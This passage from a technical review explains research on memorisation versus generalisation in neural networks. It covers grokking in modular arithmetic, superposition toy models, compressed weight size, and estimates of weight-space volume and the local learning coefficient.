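Finzi and colleagues report that computation alone can increase epiplexity. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, fit in a few lines, and an observer who could simulate every step exactly would need only those rules. An observer with less computing power does better by learning about the recurring shapes on the grid and how they move, which takes a longer program than the rules. The order of the data can also matter. Some orderings led networks to learn more structure and perform better on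 unfamiliar tasks, even though their training loss was worse. Across datasets, higher epiplexity went with better performance outside the training distribution, and the researchers use this to explain why training on text transfers more widely than training on images.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation across datasets doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with a given task. A network that trains on chess games can learn a lot about chess that doesn't help it translate French. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) proves a sharper version for a formula that other researchers have used as a quick approximation to epiplexity. It constructs two sets of image features with identical scores, such that a linear classifier gets every answer right with one set and does no better than chance with the other. For instance, features that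 separate animals from vehicles would help a classifier recognise animals, but equally varied and equally predictable features that separate bright photographs from dark ones would not.

The proof concerns the approximation, not epiplexity itself. Vivekananda and colleagues also trained image networks with several such objectives. The network whose features were easiest to predict from parts of the image identified the correct one of 1,000 ImageNet classes 3.3% of the time, compared with 7.0% for a network with much less predictable features. This is weak evidence about the behaviour of well-trained networks, because there were only two training runs per objective and all the accuracies were low.

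## Predicting whether a network memorises before it finds a rule

We can try to predict whether a network will memorise or generalise by comparing its measured storage capacity with the size of its dataset, but experiments on small transformers show that this gives the wrong answer for many networks. The prediction is based on an account by Morris and colleagues, in which models memorise until their capacity fills, "at which point 'grokking' begins", meaning that they start to generalise. They suggest, as one theory, that a network with no room left for individual examples has to share information between them, and that this sharing leads to general rules. If so, a network should memorise a dataset that is smaller in bits than its capacity and generalise from a larger one.

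### Double descent and grokking

Double descent appears when researchers compare separately trained networks. As the networks or their training sets get larger, test error falls, rises near the point where a network can only just fit its training data, and then falls again.

A linear model with two weights shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the true rule is w₁ = w₂ = 1 and training starts from zero. The input (1, 0) with the correct label 1 sets w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0, so the model returns 0 for the input (0, 1), where the rule gives 1. Suppose a second example has the input (1, 0.1) and the label 1.4 instead of the correct 1.1. The only exact fit to both examples has w₂ = 4, so the model now returns 4 for (0, 1), a larger error than before. Adding more examples usually makes an exact fit impossible, and the errors in the labels partly cancel out. If the model has more weights instead,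 there are many exact fits, and training can reach one with small weights.

Grokking is a rise in test accuracy that comes long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect in the same training run. Researchers first reported it in 2022, in small transformers learning modular arithmetic. Modulo 7, counting past 6 returns to 0, and 3 / 5 = 2 because 5 × 2 = 10, which is 3 more than 7. The network trains on some of the possible problems and is tested on the rest.

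Morris and colleagues use the word grokking, but their evidence is double descent across dataset sizes. Test loss starts to improve at roughly 100,000 passages. Each point on their curves comes from a different network trained on a different amount of text, so the curves do not show that any one network first filled its capacity and then generalised.

### Generalising with room to spare

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Yiding Song and Hanming Ye kept the dataset fixed and varied the size of the network. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on division modulo a prime p, using half of the p(p − 1) possible problems for training. Each run lasted up to 5,000 passes through the training set. The smallest networks failed to learn the task, larger ones generalised immediately, and still larger ones memorised the training problems before generalising.

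On the simple account, a network should memorise before it generalises if it is large enough to store the whole training set. For several primes, the smallest networks that solved the task were slightly too small to do this, so they had found something more compact than a table of answers. But many networks above this size also generalised without delay. At p = 149, for example, a network with about 324,000 parameters has an estimated capacity of 3.2 times the training set, yet it showed no delay for four of ten random seeds. The larger networks that did memorise first also went on to generalise, with even more of their capacity unused, so a network doesn't have to fill its capacity before it generalises.

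The capacity estimate is itself an extrapolation from smaller networks. Song and Ye obtained 0.785 bits per parameter from networks with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, trained with strong weight decay and with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network. Weight decay and dropout probably both reduce how much a network stores. If 0.785 is too low, the larger networks had even more spare capacity, which would strengthen the argument. The estimate would have to be more than three times too high to explain away the result at p = 149.

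### Timing memorisation against generalisation

Song and Ye propose that the outcome depends on whether training reaches the memorised solution or the general one first. They test this as follows:

1. Calculate the dataset complexity, which is the number of training examples n multiplied by log₂(p + 2). The vocabulary consists of p numbers and two symbols.
2. Divide it by the network's estimated capacity, 0.785 bits times the number of parameters P. The result is the capacity fraction, f.
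3. Train the network on n random inputs with random labels, and count the epochs until training accuracy reaches 99%. This is the memorisation time.
4. Train a fresh copy on the division problems, and count the epochs until accuracy on the held-out problems reaches 99%. This is the generalisation time.
5. Repeat with ten seeds at each network size, average the times, and find the size at which the two curves cross.
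6. Compare the crossing with the onset of grokking, defined as the smallest network for which every seed reaches 99% training accuracy before it reaches 98% held-out accuracy.

Memorisation times for different datasets fell roughly on a single curve, 12.07 × e^(11.1f) epochs, where f is the capacity fraction, for values of f from 0.018 to 0.513. A larger network has a smaller f for the same dataset, so it memorises faster. It also generalises faster, but at first generalisation time falls less steeply with network size than memorisation time does, and beyond some size the network memorises before it generalises.

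For p = 113, there are 12,656 problems, of which 6,328 are for training. Each label takes log₂ 115 = 6.85 bits, so the training labels take about 43,300 bits, which about 55,000 parameters can store. A network with 200,000 parameters can store about 157,000 bits, so on the simple account it should memorise. Its capacity fraction is 0.28, and the fitted curve gives about 260 epochs to memorise the equivalent random labels. A separate fit for the generalisation time, 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11), gives about 125 epochs, so by these estimates the network should generalise first.

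In the experiments, grokking began at a smaller size than this. With about 138,000 parameters, all ten seeds already reached the training threshold at least two epochs before the held-out threshold. Across the ten primes from 97 to 139, the onset was typically about 32% below the crossing. The two still rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.988, and the crossing predicted the onset better than the capacity match alone did. The onset is probably lower because a partly learned rule helps a network fit real training problems, so it reaches 99% training accuracy sooner than it would on random labels.

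Several details of the measurement affect these numbers:

- **Dropout.** Song and Ye scored training accuracy during each epoch with dropout on, but held-out accuracy afterwards with dropout off. Scoring both with dropout off makes memorisation two to fourteen times faster, which would move the crossing to smaller networks.
- **Unfinished runs.** The averages leave out runs that never reached the threshold. For a network with about 113,500 parameters at p = 113, the fitted curve gives about 2,700 epochs to memorise. Two runs with a limit of 30,000 epochs took 10,416 and 11,724.
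- **Length of the delay.** Any delay counts as grokking, even a single epoch. The results therefore concern which threshold the network reaches first, and say less about the long plateaus that made grokking famous.

Using the crossing as a forecast also requires training the network on the task, because a researcher has to watch its held-out accuracy to measure the generalisation time. Any delay would already be visible in that accuracy. Only the fitted formulas can predict the outcome for a network before it is trained.

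### A prime beyond which grokking should stop

Song and Ye tested such a prediction on primes larger than those they had used for fitting. A larger prime means more problems to memorise, which slows memorisation, while the fitted generalisation time becomes slightly shorter. Above some prime, memorisation should be slower than generalisation at every network size, so no network should consistently grok. Using a second memorisation fit, 2.94 × e^(15.5f), they calculated this threshold as p = 167.89, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193.

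The range of network sizes that consistently grokked narrowed as p increased. At 193, 197 and 199, no tested size showed a delay in all ten seeds. But there were still five cases above 168 in which a size did, three at 173 and one each at 181 and 191. Song and Ye also measured the two timescales directly at six primes from 173 to 197. The average curves crossed at all six, although the fitted formulas have no crossing there. The formulas therefore failed as exact predictions, though they were right about the trend.

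The apparent disappearance is partly due to the strict criterion. A network size does not count as consistently grokking if even one of its ten seeds generalises without delay. At p = 197, one size failed the test even though eight of its ten seeds showed a delay. Running more seeds makes the criterion harder to meet.

Reducing the training data gave better support for the idea of competing timescales. With half the problems at p = 197, no tested network size consistently grokked. Grokking returned at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the problems, and at about 107,000 with 25%. The theory implies this pattern because a smaller training set takes less time to memorise.

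The size of the offset varies between tasks. The onset was about 60% below the crossing for modular addition and multiplication, but 32% below it for division. Changing the number of layers produced almost no usable evidence, because Song and Ye could locate both the onset and the crossing in only 2 of 25 combinations of prime and depth. Anyone applying the method to a new architecture or training recipe would have to recalibrate it.

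### From storing examples to storing features

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) studies how networks small enough to draw change from memorising to generalising. Each input consists of 10,000 numbers, each zero 99.9% of the time. Each number stands for a feature, a property the input may or may not have. The network compresses the input x to two hidden numbers, h = Wx, and tries to reconstruct it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Two numbers cannot hold 10,000 features separately, but the network can represent several as overlapping directions in a plane, an arrangement called superposition.

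When there were few training examples, the network put the examples themselves in superposition. Their hidden vectors formed a regular polygon with one corner per example, while the directions for the features looked disordered. With a large training set, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. Henighan and colleagues measured the share of the hidden space that each example i receives as

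Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²,

where ĥᵢ is the vector hᵢ scaled to length one. In a regular polygon of T examples, each has a share of 2/T, so ten examples would get a fifth of a dimension each. Applying the same formula to the columns of W gives the share of each feature.

Test loss peaked between the two regimes, as in double descent, although the data contained no wrong labels. Compressing the input to two numbers always loses information, and the unavoidable errors act as noise. The weights also grew as the dataset size approached the transition and shrank once the network had learned general features.

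A hard storage limit does not explain the switch, because with unlimited numerical precision the network could fit any number of sufficiently distinct examples around the polygon. If weight decay imposed a limit by keeping the weights small, stronger decay should have caused the switch at smaller datasets. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose replication appears alongside the paper, tested this and found no apparent difference. The switch came when each feature had appeared about ten times, even when features were much rarer or more common. For the original inputs, that means about 10,000 examples. Henighan and colleagues saw general features from about 5,000 examples and Jermyn from about 20,000, a difference that neither could explain. The pattern was less clear with more than two hidden numbers.

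Jermyn then repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The network represented that example at one of the pentagon's five corners, in place of a general feature. A network can therefore memorise a repeated example in the same hidden space it uses for general features.

### Why a network gives up a memorised solution

The toy models explain what a network represents after training on different amounts of data, but grokking needs a further explanation because the solution changes while the training set stays the same. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats it as a competition between two circuits, which are parts of the network that each carry out a computation. Training builds the memorising circuit quickly and the general one slowly. Both can fit the training data, but weight decay favours whichever needs less weight norm to produce a given logit (an answer's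 score before it is converted into a probability).

The memorising circuit needs a larger weight norm with each example it stores. Suppose, for illustration, that each example adds 0.1 to its squared norm, while the general circuit has a squared norm of 100 for any number of examples. With 500 examples, the memorising circuit has a squared norm of 50, so weight decay favours it. With 2,000, its squared norm is 200, so weight decay favours the general circuit. The critical dataset size is 1,000, where the two norms are equal. Because this size depends on the circuits' relative norms, the switch can happen when the network is far below its capacity to memorise.

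Experiments confirmed two predictions about the critical dataset size. Networks trained on datasets near this size showed semi-grokking, in which test accuracy improved late but only reached a middling level (83% in one example). In ungrokking, a network that had already generalised lost its test accuracy when training continued on a dataset smaller than the critical size.

Song and Ye also found that weight decay matters. At p = 113, a tenfold increase cut the generalisation time to about a third. But weight decay isn't essential in every set-up. Without it, they still found a consistent delay followed by generalisation for at least two of the six primes they tested. Those networks used dropout, which may have discouraged memorisation in a different way.

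Song and Ye also checked what ten of their trained division networks relied on. If the nonzero numbers modulo p are listed as successive powers of a suitable number, dividing becomes subtracting positions in the list, so wave patterns along the list are useful for computing the answer. The output weights of these networks can be separated into 48 or 56 such waves, depending on the prime. Removing the four to nine strongest waves cut median accuracy from 99.5% to 53.4%, while keeping only those waves left it at 94.0%. Removing the same number of other waves at random lowered it by about 0.01 percentage points, though these waves were weaker, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. Even so, a few waves support the answers to thousands of different problems, which is strong evidence of a shared mechanism.

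### Compressed size rises and then falls

If a general circuit replaces a memorised table, the network should become easier to describe. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, tested this on modular arithmetic with p = 113. Their transformers trained on 20% of the possible problems for addition and multiplication, and 30% for subtraction and division. To estimate the complexity of a checkpoint, they used this procedure:

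1. Replace each weight matrix with a simpler approximation that keeps only its strongest components, if this takes fewer numbers to store.
2. Round the remaining numbers to multiples of a fixed step.
3. Reject the result if it changes the training loss by more than a set tolerance.
4. Compress the accepted weights with bzip2, a standard file-compression program, and record the file size.
5. Search over the number of components and the rounding step to find the smallest acceptable file.

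The compressed size of regularised networks rose as they memorised the training problems and fell as they generalised. Networks without regularisation stayed at a high compressed size and never generalised. The pattern appeared with several tolerances, although changing the tolerance changed the estimated size.

The first three steps are essential because the weights contain a lot of random detail left over from initialisation and training. When DeMoss and colleagues applied bzip2 directly to the weights, the files were 30 to 40 times larger and their size hardly changed during training. Rounding without the simpler matrices gave estimates about twice as large as the full method's and missed the rise and fall in networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. A flat curve may therefore mean that the compression method is too crude to detect the change.

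These sizes are upper bounds, since a better program might compress the same network further. The main results also allow the training loss to change by up to one unit. This is generous, because a network that gave every correct answer a probability close to one could have those probabilities drop to about 37% and still pass. One of the training methods directly penalises complexity in the weight matrices, so it was partly designed to produce a small compressed size. Networks trained with ordinary weight decay provide more independent evidence.

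DeMoss and colleagues connect compressed size to test error through a bound whose main term is √(K / 2n), where K is the compressed size in bits and n is the number of training examples. With about 2,550 examples for addition or multiplication, K would have to be below roughly 5,100 bits for the bound to rule out any level of test error, and none of their networks compressed to that size. Complexity fell as the networks generalised, but the bound does not guarantee that they would generalise. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also reports that several measures of complexity fall together at grokking, and it presents its explanation for transformers as a hypothesis about training, not a proof.

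Together with ungrokking, these results show that training can free capacity as well as use it. A network can use bits to store individual examples, replace them with a shorter general solution while still fitting the data, and return to memorising if the data change. It does not necessarily regain every degree of freedom. Compressed size measures how much detail the weights need, not how many directions remain free, and in the four-weight model the number of free directions was the same for the rule and the die rolls.

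### How much carries over to language models

Large language models train under very different conditions from Song and Ye's networks. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model whose training text, at about 3 bits per token, contains over 1,500 times as many bits as the model's estimated capacity. Song and Ye's memorisation curve covers datasets of at most about half the network's capacity. Their networks also trained on each problem tens to thousands of times, whereas most language models train on their text about once.

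Grokking is hard to define in language model pretraining. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) explains that the training loss may level off before a model has seen much of its data. A low loss on text the model has not yet seen cannot come from memorising that text, so there is no clear moment of memorisation from which to measure the delay before it generalises. The model is also trained to predict the next token but may be tested on mathematics, programming or general knowledge, each of which can improve at a different time.

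Some researchers have looked for narrower equivalents of grokking in language models. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tests for delayed learning of grammar with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. *Grokking and the Geometry of Circuit Formation* reports grokking in language models that predict the next character. Such work can show that a particular ability arrives late, but a late improvement alone does not show that the network memorised a solution first or had run out of capacity.

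Modular division also has a single rule with no exceptions, whereas language has many rules, some common and some rare, along with names and dates that no rule predicts. A model may therefore learn general rules of grammar while memorising a passage that appears hundreds of times. One capacity fraction for the training set cannot predict both outcomes, and Jermyn's results suggest that the number of times each pattern or passage recurs would be more informative.

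The timescale method may suit fine-tuning better, because it often involves many passes over a small dataset. A researcher could train one copy of the model on the real examples and another on the same inputs with shuffled labels, then compare how long each takes. The result would apply only to that model and training recipe, since a pretrained network may already contain much of the rule and find it quickly.

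## Estimating complexity from the volume of equivalent weights

Besides compressing the weights, we can estimate how much detail they need by measuring how many other weight settings produce the same behaviour. If those settings fill a large share of parameter space, it takes few bits to specify one of them.

### From a volume to a number of bits

Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, give a simple argument for this. A sender and a receiver share a random number generator that produces weight settings. The sender draws settings until one fits the data, then transmits only the number of that draw. If a fraction P of all settings fits, the sender needs about 1/P draws on average, and a number of that size takes about log₂(1/P) bits to write down. The chance that the message is more than ten bits longer than that is below one in a thousand.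 If one setting in a million fits, the message takes about 20 bits, regardless of how many weights the network has.

Nobody could run such a search for a real network, but the bits-back argument, which Hinton and van Camp published in 1993, gives the same length without one. Suppose a network has ten weights, each 0 or 1, and 64 of the 1,024 possible settings produce the same behaviour.

1. The sender trains the network and identifies the 64 settings.
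2. The sender also has an unrelated message to deliver, and uses its next 6 bits to choose one of the 64.
3. The sender transmits the chosen setting, which takes 10 bits, and then the training data, encoded with the help of that network.
4. The receiver decodes the data, repeats the same training and finds the same 64 settings.
5. The sender's choice among the 64 gives the receiver the 6 bits of the unrelated message.

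The sender used 10 bits to send the weights, but 6 of those bits also conveyed other information, so the weights took a net 4 bits, which is −log₂(64/1,024). With continuous weights, the fraction becomes a ratio of volumes.

Some of this redundancy comes from the order of the hidden units. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 1,000 hidden units has 1,000! orderings, so ignoring their order saves about 8,500 bits. But a million 16-bit weights connecting two such layers take up 16 million bits, so Bernstein and Yue conclude that swaps alone don't explain why very wide networks generalise. Most of the redundancy has to come from other changes to the weights.

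### How fast the volume shrinks

With continuous weights, the volume depends on how much extra loss, ε, we tolerate. Three loss functions of two weights, both between −1 and 1, show how differently the volume can shrink as ε falls.

| Loss | Shape | Area with loss below ε | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | Round bowl | πε | 1 |
| w₁² | Straight valley | 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | Two crossing valleys | 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) | 1/4 |

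In the bowl, the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε. In the valley, w₂ has no effect, so the region is a strip 2√ε wide and 2 long. The third loss is zero whenever either weight is zero. Its low-loss region includes every point with |w₂| < ε^(1/4), a strip of area 4ε^(1/4). Outside that strip, the region is limited to |w₁| < √ε / w₂², which adds an area of 4ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). For small ε, the terms in ε^(1/4) dominate.

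Reducing the tolerance ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ shrinks the area by a factor of 10,000 in the bowl, 100 in the valley and about 10 in the third case. Each halving of ε adds one bit to the description in the bowl, half a bit in the valley and about a quarter of a bit in the third case.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the local learning coefficient (LLC) as this exponent. Near a minimum of the loss on the whole data distribution, the volume of weights within ε of the minimum follows

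V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1)

as ε approaches zero. Here λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number that equals 1 in all three examples. The formula comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings give the same function.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that when weights affect the loss separately, each adds 1/2 to the LLC if the loss rises with its square, 1/4 if the loss rises with its fourth power, and nothing if the loss doesn't depend on it. Making the rise steeper by a constant factor doesn't change the LLC. For example, the region below a given loss has a tenth of the area for 100w₁² + w₂² that it has for w₁² + w₂², but the exponent is 1 in both cases.

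Like the count of fixed directions, the LLC cannot always distinguish memorising from learning a rule. For the three examples in the four-weight model, λ is 3/2 with either set of labels. Lau and colleagues also construct a one-weight model in which λ is lower for memorisation than for a simple function. Its output is w⁸ times the simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table, where w is the weight. Near w = 1, where the model computes the simple function, the squared error rises with the square of the change in w, so λ = 1/2. Near w = 0, where it computes the lookup table, the error rises with the sixteenth power of w, so λ = 1/16. This model is contrived, but it shows that the LLC measures how precisely the weights of a given architecture must be set, which may have little to do with how simple the task is.

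### Sampling around a trained network

Mathematicians have calculated λ for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds λ for any polynomial in two weights. For ordinary networks, Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling.

Suppose a sampler visits settings near the minimum with probability proportional to e^(−nβ × increase in loss), where n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly it avoids high loss. If the volume grows as ε^λ, the average increase in loss is λ / (nβ). Multiplying that average by nβ gives λ. To carry this out:

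1. Record the loss L(w*) of the trained network, whose weights are w*.
2. Starting from w*, change the weights by −(s/2) × [nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] plus Gaussian noise with variance s. The gradient ∇L comes from a small batch of data, s is the step size, and γ is the strength of a pull back towards w*.
3. Repeat until the loss stops rising, and discard these steps.
4. Continue for many more steps and average the loss.
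5. Subtract L(w*) from the average and multiply by nβ.
6. Average the result over several independent runs, called chains.

The noisy update is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). With a million examples and the default β = 1 / ln n, nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 would give an LLC of about 724.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimates on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions between them, because the true values for these networks are known. The estimates closely matched the true values for networks of up to 100 million parameters. This is a good test of scale, but these networks compute only linear functions, and nobody has exact values for a large transformer.

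They also trained ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each went with a lower LLC and higher test accuracy, even though most of the networks reached a training loss near zero. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between similar models measured with the same settings, because the absolute values have no independent check.

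### Settings that change the estimate

The step size matters most. If it is too small, the chain doesn't spread far enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up, sometimes until it overflows. Lau and colleagues recommend calculating how often a stricter sampler would accept the same steps, and aiming for 90–95%. Their guide advises a larger step when the rate is below this range and a smaller one when it is above. This appears to be a mistake, because a low rate indicates numerical error, which calls for a smaller step.

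Another check is to plot the loss along each chain. The loss should be flat after the discarded steps, because even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is much too low. But a steady chain can still be inaccurate. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that plain SGLD can return plausible but wrong values without warning. A version that scales the step separately for each weight gave more consistent curves over training, and failed with an obvious error when the step was too large. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a sampler of this type. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), SGLD also needed tuning before it was numerically stable.

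The temperature, 1/β, determines how far up the loss surface the sampler climbs. If the volume followed an exact power law, the temperature would not affect the estimate, because a higher temperature would raise the average loss by just enough to cancel the smaller multiplier nβ. The loss surface of a real network has different shapes at different heights, so the temperature also sets the scale of the measurement. Hoogland and colleagues found that the default temperature required very small steps on large datasets, so they replaced nβ with m / ln m, where m is the batch size. For m = 100, this is 21.7.

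Localisation, the pull γ, keeps the chain near the trained weights. If it is too weak, the chain may escape to a region with lower loss and produce a negative estimate. If it is too strong, it hides the shape of the loss. A quadratic direction shows by how much. If the loss rises as (h/2)w², where h is the curvature, the direction contributes

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. The contribution is close to 1/2 only when nβh is much larger than γ. For their two-layer language model, the text by Hoogland and colleagues gives γ = 100, and with nβ = 21.7 a direction needs a curvature of about 4.6 to contribute even half its full value. Their table of settings gives a localisation strength of 200, which would double that threshold. Anyone repeating the measurement should therefore check the code, and should try several values of γ to see whether the conclusions change.

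### Rises and falls while a transformer trains

Singular learning theory predicts that a Bayesian learner, which rates every setting of the weights by how well it explains the data, will accept more complexity as it sees more data. To a first approximation, it favours the region with the lowest value of n × loss + λ ln n, where n is the number of examples and λ is the LLC. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 20. The learner favours the simpler region until there are about 9,100 examples, and the more accurate one after that. Hoogland and colleagues looked for similar transitions during ordinary training, although SGD is not a Bayesian learner and the analogy is unproven.

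Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many checkpoints of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. Its layers contained only attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from other tokens. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500, it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token, and the LLC fell. By step 17,000, heads in the second layer had learned to look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. These four stages appeared in all five runs with different seeds. Hoogland and colleagues do not know why the LLC fell in the third stage, but suggest that it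 may involve interaction between heads.

A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, received pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input. At first it predicted roughly zero whatever the examples were, but between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use them. The LLC then fell sharply until step 320,000, while many weights in the final normalisation layer, which rescales the network's internal values, shrank to zero. The output also stopped depending on many other weights, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this accounts for part of the fall.

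This change differs from grokking, although it looks like capacity becoming free. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Its solution became simpler by specialising in the training distribution, so a falling LLC does not necessarily mean that a network has replaced stored examples with a more general rule.

These curves also go beyond the theory, which defines the LLC only at a minimum. A network halfway through training is not at one, so the chain could keep moving to lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates with sufficiently strong localisation, but they describe why this works as an open problem. The positions of the stages also depend on how much they smoothed the curve and how flat they required it to be. The best evidence that most of the stages are real is that they match independent measurements of the attention heads,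 although the final stage of each model had no such match.

### Measuring the volume itself

The LLC describes how quickly a volume shrinks but not how large it is. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the size directly. They call it the local volume, and they define it by behaviour instead of loss. A nearby setting counts if the straight line to it from the trained weights never passes through a network whose predictions differ too much from the original's. They measure the difference by KL divergence, usually with a limit of 0.01 nats per prediction (a nat is 1.44 bits). The method is as follows:

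1. Choose a random direction from the trained weights.
2. Use a binary search to find the distance r at which the KL divergence reaches the limit.
3. Calculate the volume of a ball with radius r, which is proportional to r^N for a network with N parameters.
4. Repeat for many directions and average the volumes.

Changing the weights in some directions never reaches the limit. For example, some pixels were blank in all the handwritten digits that Scherlis and Belrose used for testing, so the weights attached to those pixels could change by any amount without effect, and the volume was infinite. To keep it finite, they measure the volume under the Gaussian distribution from which the initial weights are drawn. The result is the probability that a randomly initialised network would already behave like the trained one.

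The average is correct in principle but very hard to estimate. For example, an ellipse that extends 10 units from its centre along one axis and 0.1 along the other has an area of 3.14. A line at 45 degrees reaches the edge after 0.14 units, which gives an estimate of 0.063, about 50 times too small. Half of the true average comes from lines within 0.6 degrees of the long axis, which a small sample will probably miss.

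More dimensions make this much worse. With 31 million parameters, a 1% longer radius multiplies the volume by about 10 to the power 134,000, so the largest sample determines the average. To find longer radii, Scherlis and Belrose favour directions in which the network is less sensitive to weight changes, and divide each result by a factor that corrects for this choice. For the ellipse, this is equivalent to rescaling the axes to make a circle, where every direction gives the right answer. For large networks, they take the sensitivities from Adam, a common optimiser that keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. On a network with 4,810 parameters, this method worked much better than random directions, but to their surprise, a correction using the full matrix of curvatures hardly helped.

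The remaining error is almost always an underestimate of the volume. The chance of overestimating it by a factor of 10^m is at most 1 in 10^m, whereas underestimates by millions of orders of magnitude are normal. The method therefore gives a reliable lower limit on the volume and an upper limit on the number of bits.

### Pythia 31M

Pythia 31M is a small language model with about 31 million parameters and public checkpoints. Scherlis and Belrose found that its local volume dropped quickly at the start of training and then shrank smoothly. For the fully trained model, they estimated the probability of drawing an equivalent network at random as about 1 in 10 to the power 360 million.

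Multiplying 360 million by log₂ 10, or 3.32, converts this to about 1.2 billion bits, or roughly 39 bits per parameter. A file that stores every weight as a 32-bit number specifies the network exactly in only 992 million bits, so the estimate must be well above the length of the shortest possible description.

The main reason is probably that the method misses long, flat directions. Part of the excess may also come from the initial distribution. If training moves a weight to five standard deviations from zero, the Gaussian density there is lower than at zero by a factor of e^12.5, which adds about 18 bits even if the network doesn't need that weight to be precise. The result also depends on the limit for the KL divergence. In these measurements, tightening the limit a hundredfold would add about 3.3 bits per parameter.

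A better estimate of the volume would still not measure how much data the model has stored. At Morris and colleagues' rate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, Pythia 31M could store 112 million bits, less than a tenth of the volume estimate. An untrained network has stored no data, but reproducing its outputs to within 0.01 nats would also require a long description. The local volume reflects everything that distinguishes one network's predictions from another's, including random differences from initialisation. It also ignores other regions of parameter space that fit the training data equally well, such as those reached by swapping hidden units.

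The estimate may also err in the other direction, because Scherlis and Belrose compared predictions on a sample of 20 pieces of text, totalling 10,926 tokens. A change to the weights that affects predictions only on other text, such as a memorised passage outside the sample, would appear harmless. Researchers studying particular abilities or passages have to include suitable text in the sample.

### Why the volume looks non-degenerate

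When Scherlis and Belrose varied the KL divergence limit, the volume scaled roughly as the limit to the power N/2, the exponent for a bowl in which every weight matters. LLC studies consistently find values far below N/2. Scherlis and Belrose offer two possible explanations for the difference. The KL divergence may be less degenerate than the training loss because it penalises every change in the predictions, including changes that cancel out in the average loss. Alternatively, the Gaussian weighting may be responsible because it limits how much the flat directions can contribute.

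The second explanation seems insufficient by itself. In the straight valley, the edges of the square also limit the flat direction, yet the exponent stays at 1/2 because that limit doesn't depend on ε.

Measuring along random lines could produce the same result. In the valley, a line at an angle θ to the w₁ axis leaves the low-loss strip at a distance of √ε / |cos θ|. The area calculated from that distance is proportional to ε, so the apparent exponent is 1 instead of 1/2. Only lines that run almost exactly along the valley reach the edge of the square and correct the average. In millions of dimensions, practically every random direction changes some weights that affect the loss, and those weights determine the radius. Hoogland and colleagues make the related point that a random slice of the loss surface nearly always looks like a bowl when plotted. The N/2 slope is therefore weak evidence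 that Pythia lacks degenerate directions.

Localisation biases the LLC estimate the other way, because it treats gently curved directions as almost flat. These opposite errors may explain some of the disagreement between the two methods, and the difference between loss and KL divergence may explain the rest.

### Earlier measures based on curvature

Before these methods, researchers often measured complexity through curvature alone. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) traces one such measure, the effective dimensionality, to 1979 work on curve fitting. This measure is the sum of h / (h + α) over all directions, where h is the curvature in each direction and α is a chosen threshold. For example, three directions with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 have an effective dimensionality of about 1.5 when α = 1. For a quadratic loss, the effective dimensionality with α = γ / (nβ)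 is exactly twice the localised LLC estimate.

Effective dimensionality and the LLC differ when the loss is not quadratic. Both w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ have zero curvature at the origin, so their effective dimensionality is zero, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4. Curvature also depends on how the network is parameterised. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it changes the curvature but not the function. The exact LLC is unaffected by such smooth, reversible changes. In the second transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained, two standard curvature statistics revealed only one of the four boundaries between stages.

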